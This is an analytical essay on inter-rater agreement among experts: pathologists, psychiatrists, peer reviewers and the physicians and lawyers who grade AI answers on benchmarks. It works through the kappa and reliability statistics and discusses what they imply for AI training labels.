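B-Path may have made its pathologists look worse than they are because it used so many hard slides. Atypia made up 30% of the test set but only 4% to 10% of real biopsies. Joann Elmore and colleagues later recalculated the results using the actual frequency of each diagnosis among women in their fifties. At those frequencies, the panel would have confirmed 92.3% of diagnoses, according to The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides*.

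The objection is right about the headline figure. But even after the correction, the panel would have disagreed with most diagnoses of atypia, downgrading 53.6% to benign and upgrading 8.6%. Benign tissue is so much more common than atypia that even occasional misreadings of it as atypia outnumber the true cases.

For *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues collected 792 consecutive skin lesions from eight German hospitals instead of hand-picking cases. Eight expert pathologists, with a median of 34 years' experience, classified each lesion as invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma, ordinary mole or other. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions.

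That result makes agreement look worse than it was, because unanimity among eight people is a demanding standard. The published vote counts imply that any two of them agreed on about 80% of lesions, and the overall kappa was 0.70. For non-invasive melanoma, however, kappa was 0.43, and all eight agreed on only 10 of 73 cases. The lesions were typical of what a laboratory receives but not of moles in general, because a dermatologist had found each one suspicious enough to remove.

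The right comparison for AI training depends on which questions developers choose. Some accept only questions that their current model gets wrong, which selects for difficulty, much as B-Path did. These questions may still be easy for a physician, but the 92% figure for ordinary practice is probably too high for them.

Haggenmüller and colleagues published their labelled images partly for AI research, so they had to choose one diagnosis for every lesion. On 72 lesions, no diagnosis had a majority, and the most experienced pathologist decided. Cancer drug trials often handle scans in a similar way, with a third radiologist deciding when two independent readers differ. But the eight experts diagnosed invasive melanoma in 18.8% to 28.9% of the same slides, and the pathologist who broke the ties had the highest rate. A model trained on these labels will learn that pathologist's leaning on the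 72 lesions where the panel had no majority.

The panel's diagnosis differed from the hospital's original one in 14.9% of cases. At one hospital, where two people must review every melanoma diagnosis, the figure was 5.7%, versus 17.5% to 19.3% at the five others with enough cases to compare. That hospital also used additional imaging and routine stains, so the second review may not explain the whole difference.

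### Two interviews with one patient

Psychiatrists interview patients rather than examine slides, so the field trials for the DSM-5 manual tested whether two clinicians who interviewed the same patient separately would reach the same diagnosis. The trials used ordinary clinical interviews at eleven academic centres (*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, 2013). The second interview took place between four hours and two weeks after the first (*Part III*).

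For major depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, kappa was only 0.28, which *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* calls a source of criticism. Florian Seemüller lists higher kappas for other conditions in *DSM-5*, a collection of psychiatrists' views on the manual: 0.40 for alcohol use disorder, 0.56 for bipolar I disorder, 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder, the manual's term for dementia.

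If a share $p$ of patients receive a diagnosis and both clinicians give it equally often, the chance that the second clinician confirms the first one's diagnosis is

$$p+\kappa(1-p)$$

Suppose two clinicians each diagnose depression in 30% of a clinic's patients. With a kappa of 0.28, the second clinician would confirm about half of the first one's diagnoses.

The clinicians disagreed even though they had trained in the diagnoses and followed a computerised checklist, according to *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*. The manual's criteria are in effect a rubric, so written criteria do not guarantee agreement. But not all of the disagreement came from the clinicians, because a patient may describe a bad month to one interviewer and a better week to another. This source of disagreement is absent when experts judge an AI model's answer, since they all read the same text.

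### Two committees for one paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, relies on volunteer reviewers to decide which papers to accept. In 2021 the organisers chose 10% of submissions at random and secretly sent each to two separate committees. Each committee had its own reviewers, usually at least three, and its own area chair, who recommended a decision. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*).

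That may seem tolerable, but about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. The reason is that acceptances are rare. Let $D$ be the share of all papers on which the committees disagree, and $a$ the share that each accepts. Every disputed paper is on exactly one committee's list of acceptances, so each list contains about half of them. The share of a list that the other committee would reject is therefore

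$$\frac{D}{2a}=\frac{0.230}{2\times0.227}\approx0.51$$

If each committee had accepted half of all submissions, the same 23% disagreement would have changed only 23% of the list.

Two committees deciding at random, with the same acceptance rate, would have disagreed on 35.1% of papers. Kappa is thus $1-0.230/0.351$, or about 0.34.

The list becomes even less stable when a conference is more selective. The committees recommended 29 and 25 papers for a prominent slot, and only three papers were on both lists. Agreement was just as low on ethical concerns, which were also rare. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 papers and the other's flagged 22, with three in common. Chance alone would have produced fewer than one, so the flags carried some information. A developer who asks experts to pick out the very best answers, or the few dangerous ones, should expect the same difficulty.

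This arithmetic can also make reviewers look better at spotting bad work than good. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* found that pairs of grant reviewers agreed on 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top ones, and linked this to earlier evidence that reviewers agree more readily on weaknesses. But agreement will usually look lower on whichever verdict is rarer. At NeurIPS, the second committee upheld 85% of rejections and 49% of acceptances, which were rarer, and both figures correspond to a single kappa of 0.34.

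When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers about the disputed papers, the reviewers called the paper borderline in 48% of responses, defended the original decision in 45%, and said the other committee was right in 7%. Some committees had missed something, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work.

### Why three reviewers agree less than they should

An earlier NeurIPS experiment in 2014 produced almost the same result. The two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, and again about half of the accepted list would have changed. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) notes that with so few papers, the share of the accepted list that would have stayed the same could be anywhere from about 38% to 64%. Submissions rose from 1,678 to 9,122 between the two experiments without any clear loss of consistency, which is mildly encouraging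 for data companies that are hiring experts quickly.

Cortes and Lawrence also analysed the variance in about 6,000 scores from 2014. Differences between papers contributed 1.28, differences in reviewers' strictness contributed 0.24 (less than a tenth of the total), and everything else, which they call subjective opinion, contributed 1.27. After correcting for strictness, two reviewers' scores for the same paper should have a correlation of 0.50.

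They consider this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores. But an average should be more reliable than a single score. If a single score has a reliability of 0.50, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.75 for the average of three reviewers, well above the observed 0.55. Their simulation with three reviewers per committee also overestimated agreement, predicting that the second committee would accept 63% of the papers the first accepted. The figure in the experiment was about 50%, although they put that gap within the margin of error.

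In 2021, the two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each committee was unanimous. One possible explanation is that reviewers on the same committee influenced each other when they discussed the papers, so their errors may not have been independent. Three experts who agree after a discussion provide weaker evidence than three who agree without one. A developer who wants several opinions on an AI answer should collect them separately before letting the experts talk.

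### Journals and research funders

Journal peer reviewers are inconsistent too, so NeurIPS is not unusual. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability was 0.34 for studies that used ICCs or squared correlations, and the average kappa was 0.17.

Grant reviewers are no more reliable. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.18 to 0.29 for a single review. The funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application for the average score to reach a reliability of 0.75, but they had three to five.

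The study also tested the simplest remedy for noise, adjusting for how strict each reviewer is, but this reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Together with the 2014 NeurIPS scores and the HealthBench marks, this result suggests that developers would gain little from correcting for harsh and lenient graders.

Greater expertise did not reduce disagreement either. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of an application's subject disagreed about 15% more than the model predicted for other reviewers. They may have noticed more to disagree about or received the most complex applications. In-depth reviews were associated with 6% less disagreement.

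The ICC can be low even when reviewers' scores are close together. At the Foundation Dam, individual scores differed from an application's mean by an average of 0.54 points on a scale from 1 to 7. This was the smallest disagreement among the four funders, yet Dam also had the lowest ICC, 0.18, because scores varied little from one application to another. The Norwegian Cancer Society had larger disagreements, averaging 0.66 points, but its scores were more spread out and its ICC was 0.29.

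The same effect helps explain the most discouraging result in this field. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications. But all 25 had eventually received funding, so the reviewers saw no clearly bad ones.

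Some studies report high agreement. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, a literature review, cites single-reviewer reliabilities of about 0.2 in several studies but identifies two exceptions. One, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, examined applications for European research fellowships and training networks. It found very high agreement, even before reviewers discussed their scores, and suggests that the strong applications and generally high scores may be part of the reason. If nearly every application scores well, reviewers' scores can be close even if the reviewers can't tell which application is best.

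### Whether the judgments predict anything

Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence also checked how often the 2014 papers had been cited. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with citations, measured on a logarithmic scale (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). For the 680 rejected papers they traced, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that the process identified poor papers well but did badly at identifying good ones.

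Part of that contrast arises because accepted papers cover a narrower range of scores, which lowers the correlation. If scores follow a normal distribution and the conference accepts the top quarter, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers implies one of about 0.15 among accepted papers. The actual figure was two standard errors lower than that, which gives the paper's conclusion some support, but not much.

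Unreliable scores alone can't explain such weak correlations. Given a correlation of 0.55 between committees, the average score could correlate with citations at up to 0.74 under classical test theory. Most of the gap must have another cause, most likely that citations and reviewers' scores measure different things. A sound paper on an unfashionable subject may deserve a high score but attract few citations. However, even reviewers' answers to a separate question about a paper's potential impact correlated with citations at only 0.16 among accepted papers.

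The best predictor of citations was the reviewers' confidence in their reviews, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing made reviewers more confident and other researchers more likely to cite the paper. If so, the confidence ratings partly reflected how clearly the papers were written.

Grant reviews have a similar record. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* quotes a review of health research funding that describes peer review as "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance".

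*Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* reports that researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital re-examined skin growths that pathologists had diagnosed 20 years earlier. Without seeing the original diagnoses, they classified about a third of the growths once called atypical moles as melanomas. The threshold for calling the same tissue cancer had moved. Comparing pathologists with their contemporaries in either period would not have revealed this change, because the whole profession could have shifted together.

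### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long held opposing views of expert judgment, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain reliable cues to the right answer, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with good feedback. Chess players and experienced fire commanders meet both conditions. Practice doesn't make the intuition of stock pickers or long-range political forecasters trustworthy, because their situations lack reliable cues.

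These conditions fit the pathology results fairly well. Invasive cancer usually looks distinctive under a microscope, and pathologists agree on it. Atypia is a point on a continuum between benign and malignant tissue, and it matters mainly because of a risk that may take years to show, so a pathologist rarely learns whether diagnosing it was useful. Peer reviewers can quickly learn whether a committee accepted a paper, but they have to wait years to see what became of the work.

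A contractor who grades medical answers has probably learned many of the relevant cues in the clinic. A physician who has treated patients for bleeding on warfarin, for example, has seen what happens when someone gets the advice wrong. But grading provides little feedback of that kind, because no real patient follows the model's answer. A reviewer at the data company can usually tell the contractor only whether another expert agrees, which teaches her to match her colleagues, including their mistakes.

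Kahneman and Klein also observed that professionals can be experts in some parts of their work and not in others. Treating patients well and judging written advice for an unseen patient are related skills, but they may not be the same.

### How grading AI answers differs

Physicians in a clinic can examine the patient, read the history and order more tests. B-Path's pathologists had only one slide, the woman's age and the type of biopsy, and could not ask for a second opinion. The contractor's situation is closer to the pathologists'. When she grades an answer for the patient on warfarin, she can't ask about the patient's dose, kidney function or other medicines. Two physicians may fill in those gaps differently and so disagree about the answer, even if they would treat a real patient the same way.

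The task can also be easier than diagnosis or peer review. Whether an answer tells the patient to contact a pharmacist is a much narrower question than whether a conference should accept a paper. Even authors have trouble with the broader question. In a survey that accompanied the 2021 experiment, co-authors ranking their joint papers disagreed about which was better around a third of the time.

Pay is another difference. NeurIPS reviewers are volunteers, and the B-Path pathologists received only free continuing-education credits. Contractors earn money by the hour or the task, which could make them more careful or just faster, and we can't tell which from the reliability figures for unpaid reviewers.

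Submitted papers are also a preselected group. Authors generally submit work they expect to be accepted, so reviewers see relatively few papers that nobody would defend. In 2021, the median author gave their paper a 70% chance of acceptance, when the actual rate was about 26%. The low reliability of peer review is a reasonable guide to how reliable experts are when they compare several similar answers from one model. It's too pessimistic for a set that mixes good answers with obvious blunders, where experts should agree more easily.

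The biggest difference between diagnosis and model training is the consequence of a single error. A woman may have surgery because of one reading of her breast biopsy, so it is a serious problem if the pathologist would read the same slide differently nine months later. Such reversals matter much less in a training run, which combines thousands of judgments. The shifting threshold for diagnosing melanoma is a greater concern for training, because a model would learn the threshold of whichever generation of pathologists had labelled the slides.

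## How often experts agree when they grade AI answers

Since 2025, researchers have also measured how often professionals agree about answers written by AI models, which are closer to what contractors judge than biopsy slides or conference papers are. Agreement ranged from little better than chance to nearly perfect. Much of that range reflects differences in what the graders were given and how the researchers calculated agreement.

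### General criteria for health answers

In HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, the physicians' marks described earlier cover 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, such as asking for missing information or referring someone to emergency care. In 94.1% of cases, exactly two physicians marked whether the answer met the criterion.

The physicians split on 22.5% of cases, according to Borgohain and Mariathas, and so agreed on 77.5%. Because they marked criteria as met 77.0% of the time, kappa is much lower:

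$$P_e=0.77^2+0.23^2\approx0.646,\qquad\kappa=\frac{0.775-0.646}{1-0.646}\approx0.36$$

This kappa is close to the 0.34 for the two NeurIPS committees. Physicians agree less often about a model's failures than about its successes. When one physician marks a criterion as met, a second agrees about 85% of the time, but when the first marks it as not met, the second agrees only 51% of the time.

OpenAI put the agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%. This range is probably macro F1, which gives equal weight to agreement on "met" and agreement on "not met", rather than percent agreement. Overall percent agreement is 77.5%, which is above the whole range, and for the seven groups of criteria it runs from 70% (asking for context) to 81% (expressing uncertainty). The average of 85% and 51% is 68%, which is within OpenAI's range, and Borgohain and Mariathas report a similar range of 0.57 to 0.73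 for macro F1 between physicians across HealthBench's themes.

OpenAI has since released a successor, *HealthBench Professional*, which uses conversations that physicians had with ChatGPT for Clinicians. Three or more physicians wrote each rubric and resolved their disagreements over three phases. This should catch slips and omissions, but their final agreement is weak evidence of how much they disagreed at first. OpenAI also selected the examples partly because they were difficult for its current models, so scores and agreement rates from the two versions are not comparable.

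### Ten physicians with an answer key

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) gave physicians in Germany a more clearly defined task in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*. Five models each answered 200 questions, each missing one word or phrase, from flashcards that medical students use to prepare for their state examination. Ten physicians marked all 1,000 answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained. They worked alone and could see the flashcard's answer.

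Pairs of physicians agreed on 84.1% of answers on average, with a mean kappa of 0.61 across all 45 pairs. These figures exclude answers on which either physician abstained. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Agreement would probably have been a little lower if everyone had had to choose.

Percent agreement also depended on which model wrote the answers. Physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and on 82.9% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B. Yet kappa was lower for the small model (0.62 compared with 0.66). Only about 14% of the small model's answers were correct, which raises the agreement expected by chance.

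The same ten physicians also rated each question as easy, medium or hard, and here they agreed much less, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, but it works with any number of raters and can give larger disagreements more weight. Here, a disagreement between "easy" and "hard" counted four times as much as one between neighbouring levels. The physicians had an answer key for correctness but nothing comparable for difficulty, which may depend on a physician's own training and specialty.

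One physician's opinion is therefore a poor way to select hard questions for training, and an average of several is more useful. Alpha with squared penalties is close to an ICC, so by the Spearman–Brown formula the average of ten such ratings would have a reliability of about 0.72. Most of the full set of 3,800 questions had only two or three raters, but even those averages were somewhat related to difficulty for models. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 76% of the group rated easiest and 47% of the group rated hardest.

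### Comparing finished work

Professionals often have to judge reports, spreadsheets or slides that have no answer key. In *GDPval*, a study for OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of judgment with tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, finance and software development. The tasks took an experienced professional seven hours on average.

Graders from the relevant occupation received the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional, and ranked the pieces. Each comparison took over an hour. Each model produced three outputs for each of 220 tasks, and three graders assessed each output, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model.

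Two graders agreed 70.8% of the time, under a rule that gives partial credit for ties. A grader's verdict $H$ is 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is

$$1-|H_1-H_2|$$

GDPval's agreement measure scores a pair of experts 1 if they give the same verdict, 0 if they give opposite verdicts, and 0.5 if one declares a tie and the other a win or a loss. The share of pairs that gave the same verdict was therefore somewhat below 70.8%, unless nobody declared a tie. If one pair in ten scored 0.5, for example, only 65.8% gave the same verdict. The estimate that experts who agree 71% of the time are each right 82% of the time assumes no ties, so it is probably too high for GDPval.

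The rule also raises the score graders would get by guessing. They would score 50% if there were no ties and each side won half the time, or 56% if they chose all three verdicts equally often. Correcting 70.8% for these baselines gives 0.42 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues call statistics such as Cohen's kappa less directly applicable because the verdicts are ordered, but weighted kappa exists for ordered verdicts, and its linear version gives the same half credit. They did not publish a weighted kappa, which would have shown how far agreement exceeded chance.

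Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell apart from a professional's. Agreement may therefore fall as models improve, even if graders stay just as careful. The blinding was also imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. If graders shared an opinion of AI writing, recognising it would have made them agree more often without making their judgments any better.

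### Law and finance

Lawyers who mark specific criteria agree about as often as the German physicians. In *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three attorneys applied 341 rubric items to 45 model answers to legal research questions. Their agreement was 83.4%, with a kappa of 0.64.

The paper's text describes the 83.4% as agreement with the majority of the three attorneys, but its table gives it as agreement between pairs. If it is agreement with the majority, the attorneys split on half of the items, and pairs of them agreed only 67% of the time. If it is agreement between pairs, they split on a quarter of the items, and each attorney sided with the majority 92% of the time. The table is more likely to be right, since the comparison is between attorneys according to its notes. The choice of questions also favoured agreement, because the benchmark includes only those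 with an answer objective enough for attorneys to agree on.

The best available figure for finance also covers law. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, contains 1,100 questions with 19,356 criteria collected from 182 professionals. When two experts marked answers to 101 of the questions, their average kappa was 0.59.

PRBench also reports a more favorable figure, that experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria themselves, but this doesn't measure how often they agree when grading answers. The independent expert saw a finished rubric, which another expert had already reviewed and edited, and marked each criterion as acceptable or not. Accepting a sensible criterion is easier than thinking of it, and the figure doesn't show how many of the same criteria two experts would have written separately.

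Lawyers agreed less when they scored whole documents. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recruited 51 practising attorneys, 40 of them through the data company Snorkel AI, so most were expert contractors. A model wrote answers to 30 tasks from commercial legal practice, with instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate. The attorneys scored some answers against rubrics and compared others in pairs. In the 206 cases where different attorneys scored the same answer with a rubric, the inter-rater reliability was 0.44.

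In the comparisons, an attorney's choice matched the majority of the other attorneys 66.2% of the time. This measures agreement about quality levels, since the attorneys usually saw different answers of each level. The figure is also less impressive than it looks, because it compares each attorney with a majority. Attorneys chose the better level 66.9% of the time, and if that chance were the same for every attorney and task, any two would choose the same level only 56% of the time.

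Even this modest agreement may be largely due to length. The better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore had 12 of the attorneys judge 300 pairs again, after replacing the weaker answer with a new one that was longer than the excellent answer. The attorneys had preferred the excellent answer 70.3% of the time, but now preferred it 43.7% of the time. Yang and colleagues estimate that length was associated with about two-thirds of the original preference. Longer legal answers may contain more useful analysis, so this doesn't prove that the attorneys were biased toward length.

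The attorneys took a median of under two minutes per comparison, while GDPval's graders took over an hour. The two studies differ in too many other ways for the small gap in agreement to show how much the extra time helped.

Experts can agree closely when they are checking for something narrow. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers checked a model's reasoning against a list of legal issues and reached an alpha of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement.

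### Why the figures do not form a ranking

| Source and field | What graders judged | Graders | Percent agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, from Borgohain and Mariathas; medicine | Whether an answer meets a general criterion | 186 physicians, usually two per case | 77.5% | Kappa 0.36 (calculated above) |
| Philipp and colleagues; medicine | Whether an answer is correct, with a key | Ten physicians | 84.1% | Kappa 0.61 |
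| Philipp and colleagues; medicine | Difficulty of a question, on three levels | Ten physicians | – | Alpha 0.21 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues; 44 occupations | Which piece of work is better, ties allowed | Three per model output | 70.8%, with half credit for some ties | – |
| Drozdov and colleagues; law | Whether an answer meets a specific criterion | Three attorneys | 83.4% | Kappa 0.64 |
| Akyürek and colleagues; finance and law | Whether an answer meets a specific criterion | Two experts | – | Kappa 0.59 |
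| Yang and colleagues; law | Score of a document on a rubric | 51 attorneys, 206 overlapping scores | – | Reliability 0.44 |
| Yang and colleagues; law | Which of two quality levels is better | 51 attorneys | 66.2%, with the majority of the others | – |
| *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*; law | Whether reasoning covers a legal issue | Two lawyers | – | Alpha 0.87 |

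Kappa exaggerates the difference in reliability between the two groups, because HealthBench's physicians passed 77% of what they saw. Their kappa is 0.36, and the German physicians' is 0.61. But if errors are independent and equally common on good and bad answers, HealthBench's 77.5% agreement means that each physician is right 87% of the time, and the German physicians' 84.1% agreement means 91%. The German physicians also had an answer key.

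The choice of statistic can matter more than the graders do. Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For pass-or-fail marks with a pass rate $\pi$, it sets chance agreement at $2\pi(1-\pi)$, which falls as the marks become more lopsided, whereas kappa's estimate rises. For HealthBench this gives

$$\text{AC1}=\frac{0.775-0.354}{1-0.354}\approx0.65$$

The same marks therefore give an agreement score of 0.36 or 0.65. In *LP-Eval* (2026), a law student and a research assistant with a law doctorate rated model-written statements of law and reached an AC1 of 0.96, with nearly all of their ratings high. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) used a related statistic for two legal annotators, whose average scores for one quality were 4.89 and 4.79 out of 5. The statistic was never below 0.93, although on one dimension the annotators gave the same score only 64%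 of the time. According to the paper, kappa would be unstable on ratings so concentrated at the high end. But a high AC1 can't show that the graders would recognise a bad answer, because they saw so few.

Measured agreement also depends on whether researchers compare a grader with one colleague or with a whole group. Using the same marks, Philipp and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.61 between pairs of physicians, but 0.71 between one physician and the majority of the other nine. A model grader therefore gets an unfair advantage when researchers compare its agreement with a majority to the agreement between two experts.

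Differences in what the experts graded are harder to correct for. HealthBench's criteria were general, Legal Research Bench's questions had objective answers, and the attorneys in JudgmentBench compared answers that one model had deliberately written at different levels of quality. Even the same graders, measured with the same statistic, would agree at different rates on these materials.

### Whether non-experts would do as well

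The studies in the table can't show how much expertise adds, because none had laypeople grade the same answers as the professionals. The only comparisons are between more and less specialised experts. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less about questions in their own specialty. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases she had marked, so they could easily have missed a real effect. In JudgmentBench, attorneys at every level of experience identified the better work more often by comparing pieces of work than by using rubrics, though the difference was smallest among the most senior.

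An answer key seems to make expertise less necessary. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the authors marked a model's answers to legal questions using the official answers and the relevant legal texts. Their kappa was 0.88, higher than for any of the lawyers' pass-or-fail marks above. They considered specialised legal knowledge unnecessary for the task, although it had gone into the official answers.

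A developer might therefore save money by paying experts to write reference answers and other people to grade AI answers against them. But if a reference answer is wrong, every grader who uses it would make the same mistake.

### Errors in questions that experts wrote

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions that specialists in many fields wrote to test AI models. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, used human experts and AI to check the chemistry and biology questions and concluded that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. The exam's developers later did their own check and arrived at 18%. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

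A larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered the whole exam. It combined reviews by outside experts, repeated attempts by several AI models and a final decision by the team's own experts. The team kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed the other 689 as uncertain.

The 73% is better understood as the share of questions that careful reviewers were unwilling to approve as written than as the share with wrong answers. A question remained unchanged only if it had a correct answer, a clear and complete statement, and no serious ambiguity. Some revisions corrected notation or added a missing assumption, and some questions were uncertain because they belonged to fields where correctness is hard to establish.

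Models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose statement or answer had been wrong. Part of this gain may come from the audit method, since the auditors used models' answers to help find the errors. But the gain also suggests that models sometimes lost points for correct answers on the original exam.

The way the developers selected questions probably made the errors more common. They kept questions that leading models got wrong, and a model will nearly always "fail" a question whose reference answer is false. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have a false answer and that models correctly answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter keeps all of the false questions and a fifth of the sound ones, so the share of false answers among those it keeps is

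$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times0.2}\approx0.21$$

If the models improve and answer 90% of the sound questions correctly, the share rises to 34%, even though the experts are as careful as before. The same thing can happen in training when developers pay contractors for questions that the current model fails, because as the model improves, a larger share of those questions will come with wrong answers.

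### The missing figures for training data

All of these agreement rates come from benchmarks and research datasets. Papers about training rarely report how often the people who supplied the judgments agreed. Most of the experiments on noisy labels described earlier don't show this either, because the researchers added the errors themselves.

Even benchmarks, which are built to measure, don't always report how often their human graders agree. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of automatic grading in law, lists 19 studies, and Nagl could find no agreement figure for the human graders in seven of them. In one of the seven, *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts scored the answers independently, but the published kappa of 0.59 is the average agreement between a model grader and each expert.

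Agreement in training data could be lower than in the table, because benchmark authors often take more care than is practical for a large data project. Legal Research Bench took about four attorney-hours per question, and GDPval's tasks went through an average of five human reviews. Agreement could also be higher, because a data company can train its contractors on one set of guidelines for months, and the German physicians had no such training.

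Measuring how often experts agree would not be expensive. LexRubric's three experts scored 50 answers for a total of about $221. At American rates, having a second expert grade 400 answers that a first had already graded would cost about $5,700, assuming ten minutes per answer and Mercor's January average of $86 an hour. If the true agreement rate were 78%, the rate measured in a random sample of 400 answers would usually be within four percentage points of it.

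## Whether expert disagreement is error or a difference of principle

When one physician passes an answer and another fails it, one of them may have misread it, or both may have read it carefully but disagree about what a patient needs to hear. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) points out that kappa and similar agreement statistics cannot separate raters' errors from real subjectivity or vague guidelines.

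A developer can outvote errors by asking more people, but outvoting a considered professional view removes it from the model without anyone having decided to remove it. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) counts a label as noise when it does not match what the rater really thinks, for instance because she was tired or the instructions were ambiguous. This definition separates slips from considered judgments, but a considered judgment can still be wrong, like that of the two physicians who sincerely would space out the warfarin pills.

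Two studies from 2026 suggest different answers. Borgohain and Mariathas found that disagreement in HealthBench had little to do with who the physician was and was more common when the conversation lacked information. Jafari and colleagues found that three psychiatrists applied stable standards that were incompatible with one another.

### Dividing up the HealthBench marks

Borgohain and Mariathas code every mark as 1 (met) or 0 (not met) and fit the model

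$$y=\mu+a_{\text{physician}}+b_{\text{criterion}}+e$$

Here $\mu$ is the average mark, $a$ is how far a particular physician tends to lie above or below it, $b$ is the same for a particular criterion, and $e$ is the remainder. The next step is to estimate how much $a$ and $b$ vary. Even if all physicians were equally strict, their pass rates would differ somewhat by luck. The average physician made about 330 marks, so luck alone would typically move a pass rate by about two percentage points. Only the spread beyond this counts as a difference in strictness.

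| Source | Variance | Share of total | Typical effect on the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% | 7 percentage points |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% | 17 percentage points |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% | – |

(The typical effect is the square root of the variance.)

Borgohain and Mariathas count everything their model leaves unexplained as noise. This overstates the noise because their model has no term for the case being rated. The fuller decomposition in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) includes one.

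*L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, shows how open to interpretation such results are. It fits a similar model to practitioners' ratings, again without a term for the item, and leaves 67% to 73% of the variance unexplained. It treats this unexplained variance as evidence that the practitioners shared a sense of quality. But the variance includes both differences in quality between items and noise, so on its own it supports neither interpretation.

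HealthBench's split rate can be used to divide the 81.8% into noise and differences between cases. By the earlier calculation, about 62% of the variance is disagreement within cases. Strictness accounts for 2.4 points of this, which leaves about 60 for pattern and occasion noise. The other 22 points of the 81.8% are differences between cases that physicians tended to see alike.

If physicians differ on principle, each should read the same criterion the same way every time. Borgohain and Mariathas tested for this by adding a term for each combination of physician and criterion. The term accounted for 8% of the total variance, about half of the share previously attributed to the criterion. Together with differences in strictness, these stable habits would make up about a sixth of the disagreement within cases. The estimate is rough because the new term would be expected to reduce the unexplained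 variance, which did not change. It also misses principles that apply only to some cases, such as a physician's reluctance to recommend opioids.

### Missing context and genuine uncertainty

Most attempts to predict which cases would split physicians failed. A model that used the length of the answer, the wording of the criterion and similar features ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that used a numerical representation of the full text did no better than guessing. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed reliably in how often physicians disagreed. Physicians disagreed less about answers that nearly everyone passed, but this is partly circular, because the physicians' own pass rate was the measure of quality.

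The clearest result concerns missing information. In a separate process, physicians had tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share on which physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing made the odds of expert disagreement 2.55 times as high. Genuine medical uncertainty had no visible effect, although the confidence interval ranges from 18% lower odds to 25% higher.

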